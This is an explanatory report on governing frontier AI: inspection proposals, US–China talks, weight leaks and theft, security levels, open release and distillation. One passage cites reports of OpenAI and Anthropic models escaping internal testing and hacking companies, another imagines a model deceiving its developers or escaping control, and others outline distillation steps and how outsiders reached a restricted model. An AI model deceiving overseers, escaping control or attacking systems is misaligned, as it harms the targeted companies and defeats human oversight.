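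Whistleblowers are hard to protect across borders. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports of AI Act breaches. Someone in Beijing could use it, but the EU couldn't stop that person's employer or government from retaliating. China's counter-espionage law, which legislators widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, so an engineer who described a sensitive project to foreign officials could face prison.

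Such reports can be valuable, but risky for the people who make them, as they have been in the nuclear field. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear complex, and he then spent 18 years in prison. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors confirmed this when they visited the site a few months later. A tip about an AI laboratory would be harder to follow up, because no international body has a right to visit one.

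### Proposals for inspection and exchange

Belfield (2024) sets out the most detailed plan for such a body in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The body would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country would first regulate its own developers and require them to give notice of large training runs. An International AI Agency would then set common safeguards and check whether countries followed them. It would begin with model tests and cooperation among existing national institutes, and try data-centre inspections later.

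The incentive to join a Secure Chips Agreement would be access to the most advanced chips, which countries without a certified system of regulation could not import. Belfield would start with a chip registry much like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, then audit a random sample of the chips.

Cloud companies could do some of the agency's work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. A cloud company would have to confirm the notice before renting computers to the developer. This would catch a developer that had forgotten to report or hoped nobody would check. Like other customer checks, it would miss a developer with its own data centre, and a developer without one could look for a supplier in a country outside the system.

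The board also suggests neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together. Each side could run sensitive tests there without handing its secrets to the other. Experts disagree about whether hardware could settle claims between hostile states. The most optimistic estimate in the brief is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic experts think it is impossible.

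The United States has already tried trading chips for oversight on a smaller scale. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let foreign data-centre operators buy more chips if they met security and reporting conditions. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. In November 2025, it approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, also on security and reporting conditions. Such deals can give American officials information about particular buyers, but an international agency would also have to give other countries information about American developers, which these deals don't provide.

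### How well does the nuclear comparison work?

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they are looking for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it keeps accounts of such material. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 88, they need an explanation for the missing two.

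Inspectors could count chips in the same way, and the task would be easier in one respect because fewer companies are involved. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips don't have a fixed relationship to dangerous models, as plutonium does to bombs, because the same chips can train one model after another and developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have experts lower the legal limit when a model reached a given level with less compute than before. Members of such a treaty would have to renegotiate it repeatedly or trust the experts with a great deal of power.

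Large AI sites are also easy to find because they use so much power. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP and need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. But the threshold in American state laws is 10^26 FLOP, only 1/2,000 as much compute, so an agency that kept today's threshold would also have to watch many smaller sites.

Inspectors who find a site still have to work out what its owner has done there. At an enrichment plant, they can wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for uranium particles, which may reveal undeclared work. Training a model leaves no comparable residue on chips. Unless the chips store evidence of past training, as in Shavit's scheme, an inspector who arrives a month after a training run may find them answering customers' questions, with no sign of the earlier work.

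The comparison with nuclear material fails for model weights, because copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, whereas stealing two kilograms of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. An agency could count every chip correctly and still not know how many copies of a model existed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and doesn't require them to accept the full inspections that apply to other members. An AI inspection agency would most need to inspect those two countries, a political difference that is less often discussed. Arms-control treaties between rivals may be a closer precedent. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections of each other's nuclear forces a year, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

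Belfield accepts that the plan depends on compute remaining the main driver of progress, and that it would be much less attractive if developers could train frontier models across scattered sites or with far less hardware. Even then, an agency could share test methods and compare results without having to count anything.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far backed the proposals that require the least access to one another's laboratories.

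| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint testing of a released foreign model | The United States and Britain have done it |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed, without public rules for its use |
| US–China exchange of testing methods | Planned, according to the US Treasury Secretary |
| Chips in return for oversight | American conditions on some sales, but no treaty |
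| Worldwide chip registry | On paper only |
| International agency with inspectors | On paper only |

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that the talks would give the United States intelligence about China's progress and weaknesses, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China could learn about American developers in the same way, which may be one reason both sides kept talking.

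China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Both announced the agreement, China through Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would count or what a warning would contain. By mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

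The international convention on reporting nuclear accidents is a closer parallel to this channel than the IAEA's inspections are. States adopted it after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which the Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, including the time, place and nature of the accident. The AI channel has no published list of the details to report. It also has no equivalent of the Swedish detectors, since a model that deceived its developers or escaped their control might leave no trace that a foreign government could recognise.

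US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If they did, American officials could learn how China tests its models, though not necessarily the results.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), mentions Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control, but no military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in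 charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Checking it would require access to military systems, which are even more secret than commercial models.

An international agency looks unlikely under these conditions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that could constrain AI. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The administration says the limits protect an American lead, and it has not offered to relax them in return for inspections.

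China might not accept such an offer anyway. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. The offer would be worth less to China as it opened chip factories and caught up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle import duties and the future of a tariff truce.

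## How model weights spread: leaks, theft and open release

Inspectors under an AI treaty would look for chips and training runs, but a trained model's weights are much easier to move. News reports use "leak" for several kinds of event, only some of which put a working copy of a model outside the developer's control.

| What happens | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
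| Unauthorised access to a hosted model | The model's answers | Shut the users out |
| Exposure of source code | Programs for training, running or using a model | Keep the model itself private |
| Loss of the weights | A working copy | Ask websites to remove it |
| Deliberate publication | A working copy, usually with instructions | Enforce its licence against companies it can identify |

In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code. Competitors could study how the tool worked, but the code didn't contain any model weights, and the tool still sent users' requests to Anthropic's servers. Stolen training code would be more useful to a rival, but the rival would still have to pay for a training run.

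The word "escape" causes similar confusion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, described OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped internal testing and hacked companies, including Hugging Face. A model can attack another company's computers by sending commands over a network while its weights stay on its developer's servers.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, makes a file of one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so the time needed to send the file over a connection of one gigabit a second is

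(10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but stores them in a little over half a byte each on average. Willison (2026) gives the size of the published file as 1.56 terabytes, which the same connection would move in about three and a half hours.

Because model weights are large files, developers can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a terabyte is the size of about 170 million such answers. A group of servers limited to sending out 10 megabits a second could still deliver about 200 answers every second, but a thief would need more than nine days to extract a terabyte of weights, during which the developer could notice the theft.

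A thief could transfer the weights faster by compressing them first. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a derived model on Hugging Face, stores most of K3's parameters in about 2.5 bits each. At that rate the whole model would take up about 875 gigabytes, a little over half its published size. Compression usually reduces a model's accuracy somewhat, which a thief might accept.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. The largest model had 65 billion parameters. On 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. A week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

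Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. The notices made the files harder for casual users to find, but people kept sharing them through BitTorrent. In June, two US senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of the release. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, in July, and this time anyone who accepted its licence could download the weights.

The second well-known case began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Its answers were so good that users suspected it came from the French developer Mistral. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral, but he did not demand that the model be removed. Users soon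 began merging Miqu with other models.

Meta and Mistral had both given the weights to outsiders, and any one recipient could leak them without breaking into the developer's computers. A developer that keeps every copy on its own servers avoids this risk but has to control who can use those servers.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview to itself and limited access to about 40 companies, which were to use the model to improve their security. A small group of outsiders still gained unauthorized access to the model. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* reports that their access began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model.

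The group that gained access to Anthropic's AI model Mythos met in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group combined that member's access with information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, which helped them guess the model's online address. The article describes people using the model and gives no sign that they obtained its weights, despite the word "leaked" in its headline.

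Anthropic found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks later. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off. Anthropic could do so at any time by closing the contractor's route to the model, whereas Meta could not disable the copies of LLaMA on other people's computers.

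David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a Discord group could get into Mythos, China must already have done so. He gave no evidence of a Chinese breach. He also said that thousands of employees at the approved companies probably had access, so some unauthorised use was almost inevitable.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that a frontier model's weights were stolen in 2025 or 2026. Many reports of "model theft" concern distillation, which doesn't require a copy of the weights. For example, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes accusations by American agencies that six Chinese companies used distillation on a large scale.

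This is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The developer may never notice the copying. Even if it does, the state laws rarely require a report, and the EU keeps the reports it receives confidential. A spy agency that obtained a model would also have good reason to keep that secret.

People have stolen other secrets from AI developers. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account over about a year, starting in 2022. Google didn't discover the copying until late 2023. The files were much smaller than a frontier model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data probably wouldn't have stopped him.

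### How secure are the weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, examined 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing an employee, breaking into the building and planting a flaw in software the developer buys. The report defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
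|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

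A developer could begin by moving all copies of the weights to a few closely guarded systems and giving fewer people access to them. Higher security levels require hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them, and eventually computers with no internet connection. In 2024 the RAND researchers thought that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

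Leading developers' public commitments mostly correspond to about SL3. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, asks signatories to protect weights from insiders and from outside attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic adopted stricter security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It required a second person's approval for access to the weights and began to limit outgoing data, but its standard was below SL4 because it excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

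Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security at about RAND's SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are goals for future models and don't show how secure Google's current weights are. xAI wrote in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Outsiders can't check any of these statements, because a developer that described its defences in detail would help attackers plan around them.

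Security also slows down researchers, who need access to the weights to improve a model but have to go through approvals and use isolated computers. Companies that sell their models through several cloud services have to protect copies in more places. A laboratory that moved to SL4 on its own could fall behind its competitors, so the RAND levels may be more useful as a common standard in law or in a licence than as advice to individual companies.

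### Remedies after release

Once the weights are public, a developer or government can still make them harder to find and use. The simplest way is to send a takedown notice to a website that hosts them. GitHub and other American sites usually comply with copyright notices because the law then protects them from liability, so a developer may get a file removed without having to prove that it owns the rights. It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all, since a machine, not a person, calculates them.

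Takedowns can also remove too much. After the Claude Code accident, GitHub responded to Anthropic's notice by disabling about 8,100 code repositories, including legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had published itself. Anthropic withdrew most of the request. Takedowns of a leaked model can also miss copies, because a user can rename or compress the file before uploading it again.

Hosting sites can block a model without receiving a takedown notice. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a small model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on abusive forum posts, but users had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, and other users uploaded a copy so that existing software would keep working.

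Some copies are easy to trace. For example, Hugging Face labels one user's copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* as a duplicate of the company's own. This label may be lost if someone changes the file or moves it to another site, and investigators then have to identify the model from its weights or behaviour.

Cloud companies have more influence over very large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Moonshot released the K3 weights on 27 July 2026, and within hours seven providers were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. A government could order the providers in its own country to stop. But a customer could instead run a compressed K3 on one rented server with eight high-end chips, which would cost $32 an hour at an assumed $4 per chip. The cloud company might not know which model the customer was running unless it inspected the customer's files.

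According to Axios, the order that the Trump administration considered would also have made American hosts of Chinese models accept liability for any breaches. That would have given hosts a strong reason to check models carefully or stop offering them. The order would not have affected someone who downloaded a model and ran it privately.

Developers can also use licences to restrict large companies. Willison explains that K3's licence requires a business that sells access to AI models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million over any 12 months. This protects Moonshot's sales, and a company of that size is easy to find and sue, but a criminal group that had downloaded the weights would ignore the licence.

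Warnings to users can help when the users themselves are at risk, but people who want to misuse a model have no reason to heed them. A bank might avoid a model after learning that hidden instructions could easily hijack it. Warnings have not stopped the broader growth of Chinese models. CAISI published its critical evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones that summer and then widened their lead. These figures measure total use, so some cautious organisations may still have followed the advice.

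### Open release and derived models

Far more models spread through open release than through leaks. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models on its site by the end of 2025, nearly double the number a year earlier. Most are far less capable than frontier models, and many are slightly modified versions of the same few originals.

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common starting point for derivative models. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year, or roughly 40,000 in total. Spending ten minutes reviewing each new one would take 30 to 35 hours of work a day.

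Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). The company may be counting models on other sites or using a looser definition. Neither figure includes models that businesses have adapted privately. Both also count tiny edits and major improvements equally, so they show how widely a family of models has spread but little about what the derivatives can do.

Download counts have similar limits. According to Fortune, Hugging Face's totals for 2026 were 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Officials can't work out from these totals how many people hold a copy, because one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times and a single download can supply a whole organisation.

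Developers publish their weights partly for commercial reasons. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access after other companies begin hosting its model. Open release also lets it reach users it lacks the hardware to serve. American chip controls have made computing power scarce for Chinese laboratories, which makes open release more attractive to them. The controls, which made Chinese models harder to train, may therefore also have encouraged their spread.

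### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Before publishing them, it tried to limit the model's hacking ability. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed during development that this ability grew with further training. It traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the public version's training and kept ordinary programming tasks.

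The company then compared the public version with one that had kept the material. In its test, a model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run its own commands. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. Each model had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
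|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives comparison figures for K3 and DeepSeek, which also come from Moonshot. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by about 57 points, and the removal lowered it by less than ten. Much of a model's hacking skill seems to come from its ordinary programming skill, so a developer may not be able to remove the hacking skill without making the model worse at programming.

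The timing of the removal also mattered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training data.

Removing dangerous text before training can work better than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text about biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject, even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the question. This approach may suit biology better than hacking, since specialised facts are easier to leave out than a general ability to write code.

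AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company argued that closed models with stronger hacking skills had been available for at least three months. This comparison understates the effect of releasing the weights, because the developer of a closed model can screen requests and ban users. Existing open models are a better baseline. DeepSeek's open model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on the same test, so by Moonshot's figures the release probably added little to the hacking ability people could already download.

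The company chose the standard, ran the test and made the decision itself. American officials had no role because the White House's review framework does not cover released open models. In October, China proposed rules that would restrict exports of some AI hacking tools, which could affect later releases if officials decide the rules cover general models. Moonshot's comparison of versions with and without the security material is more useful to outsiders than a promise that a model is safe, and regulators could ask other developers for the same comparison.

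### The cases for openness and restriction

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open models a good example. According to ORF Middle East, the company used a Chinese open model for its defence because it could run the model on its own machines, keep sensitive material in-house and pay much less than for a leading closed model. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations afford to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

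Open models also give users more independence. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists lower costs and a wish for more control over AI among the reasons for their growth. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the supplier raises prices or a government orders access to be cut, as happened with Fable 5. Researchers can examine the weights and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Smaller developers depend on published models because they can't pay for a frontier training run. They have less say in policy than large companies, and *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed its framework.

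Supporters of restriction point out that the same model helps attackers, who can use it without anyone watching. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* sets out this concern. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, they found its safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work. A developer could fix such a weakness in a hosted model for every user at once. With an open model, it can publish a better version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

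The harm this causes depends partly on how quickly defenders can act. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may be available without the same safeguards. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, a large bank may have time to repair its main systems, but a small water company with old equipment and no security staff may not, even if it can download the same model.

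A developer can release a closed model's weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare, but it can't withdraw weights it has already released. That favours delay when a model would be clearly more dangerous than any existing open model and testers haven't yet established what it can do. The case for delay is much weaker when a model adds little to what people can already download, because keeping it closed would deprive honest users of it and barely hinder attackers.

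## How capabilities are reproduced without the weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still lose its lead, because other companies can build models with similar abilities. They can train a model on the answers of the developer's model, which is called distillation, or develop one independently, which takes less compute every year. Tighter security around the weights doesn't prevent either, because neither requires copying them.

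### Training on another model's answers

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. A company that wanted a teacher's programming skill would work through roughly these steps:

1. Write many thousands of programming problems, or have a model write them.
2. Send the problems to the teacher and save its answers, with as much of the reasoning as it shows.
3. Discard the bad answers, for instance by running each program to see whether it works.
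4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

A developer that distils its own model can learn more from each answer than an outside customer can. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the teacher gives "rise" a 60% chance and "increase" 30%, the student can learn that either word would do. The customer usually sees only the word that the teacher produced. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers give the example of Meta, which had full access when it used Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, as the teacher for two smaller ones.

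The student learns only what the teacher's answers demonstrate, such as how to break a problem into parts or when to use a tool. A student that started with little medical knowledge might learn to sound like a doctor and still get the medicine wrong. It is also unlikely to learn the teacher's safeguards, because its developer collects useful answers and has no reason to collect refusals. The developer would have to add safeguards of its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that dangerous abilities could spread through distillation without their protections.

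A teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write tasks for reinforcement learning. The student then learns partly from its own successes, so it could eventually do better than the teacher at some tasks.

### The campaigns against Claude

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

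| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use | Request data, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

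Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service opened another.

A single request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, could look harmless, so Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations on the same request from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods or synchronized their requests. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

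The public response was largely sceptical. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that commentators pointed to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, including a case over scraping Reddit, and noted that Anthropic had settled authors' copyright claims for $1.5 billion in 2025. The article included no reply from the three companies. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic's accusations against the companies are true.

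It is harder to tell how much the companies gained. Anthropic published totals and conclusions but no logs outsiders could check, and some of the exchanges may have been ordinary work by programmers who liked Claude. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to teach reasoning to several smaller models, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could plausibly have made a large difference, but DeepSeek's 150,000 would have been a modest addition to its own research.

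Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that this strengthened the case for export controls on chips. The counts alone don't establish that. A better test would be to train the same student model with and without Claude's answers, much as Moonshot later did with its security material, but only the accused companies could run it on their own models.

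Distillation also takes too little compute for a regulator to notice. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would contain 32 billion tokens. To train a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters on all of them once would take

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP

or about 1/460 of what V3's pre-training took. The teacher's owner has a much better chance of noticing than an official who watches chips and electricity.

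### Accusations from Washington

OpenAI had made a similar complaint in January 2025, when it told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In September 2026 the US government made much broader accusations. A joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and that it was the core of these companies' AI development.

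Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies listed models that DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but every Claude model on the list came out after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but one of the listed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on 29 September 2025, after the period they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download.

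The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days to use Fable 5 before the release. That could have been enough for some late training, given how fast MiniMax switched models, but Fable 5 can hardly account for most of what K3 can do.

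The agencies' evidence may be stronger than their summary, but "core" seems too strong a word for companies that also do very large training runs of their own. Distillation is probably best seen as a way for them to save on research and compute, which they have good reason to do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

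The advisory recommended that American companies watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and compare records with cloud companies and resellers. Anthropic had already begun sharing technical clues with other laboratories. The agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but a legitimate customer wrongly flagged would get worse answers without knowing why.

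None of this stops a company from buying records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) called this route more elusive than direct attacks. It also reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Technical flaws can also create openings. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described one at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another.

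Outsiders must be able to query a model to distill it. They can't query one that its developer uses only internally, so distillation usually begins at release.

### Why the same ability takes less compute each year

A company with no access to a teacher can wait for training to become cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with two relationships:

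compute = money spent × operations per dollar

performance = what the best available algorithm achieves with that compute

Better chips increase the computing power that a dollar buys. In the years to 2021, it doubled about every two years, or rose about 1.4-fold a year. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year, or roughly 160-fold in four years. The actual fall was slightly faster. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

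Legal thresholds are set in operations, not dollars, so only better algorithms can bring the training of a given capability below them. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and better algorithms cut this to a third each year. The rental costs below assume H100s at 40% utilisation and a constant $2 an hour.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million |
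| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million |

The compute needed to reproduce the ability starts at California's threshold and drops below the EU's soon after the second year. By the third year, a company could reproduce the ability with 1,000 rented chips in about 107 days. The timing depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement is assumed to fall. If it halved each year, it would stay above the EU's threshold for 3.3 years, but if it fell fivefold each year, it would drop below in about 17 months.

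Pilz and his co-authors call this spread to smaller developers the access effect. The same improvements also produce a performance effect, because the leaders can use them too. In the example, a leader that still used 10^26 FLOP after three years could train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. If it also raised its compute fivefold a year, it would have the equivalent of more than 3,000 times its original compute. Small developers could therefore reach today's abilities while falling further behind the frontier.

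The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement has little value and other developers have caught up. Secrecy helps leaders keep their advantage. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues expected unpublished methods to spread mainly when employees changed jobs or other researchers rediscovered them.

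Another assumption of the model is that new abilities appear first where the most compute is. Specialised tools can be exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools might one day help someone design a biological weapon. A compute threshold set for frontier models would miss such tools from the beginning.

### The falling price of use

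Running a model has also become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

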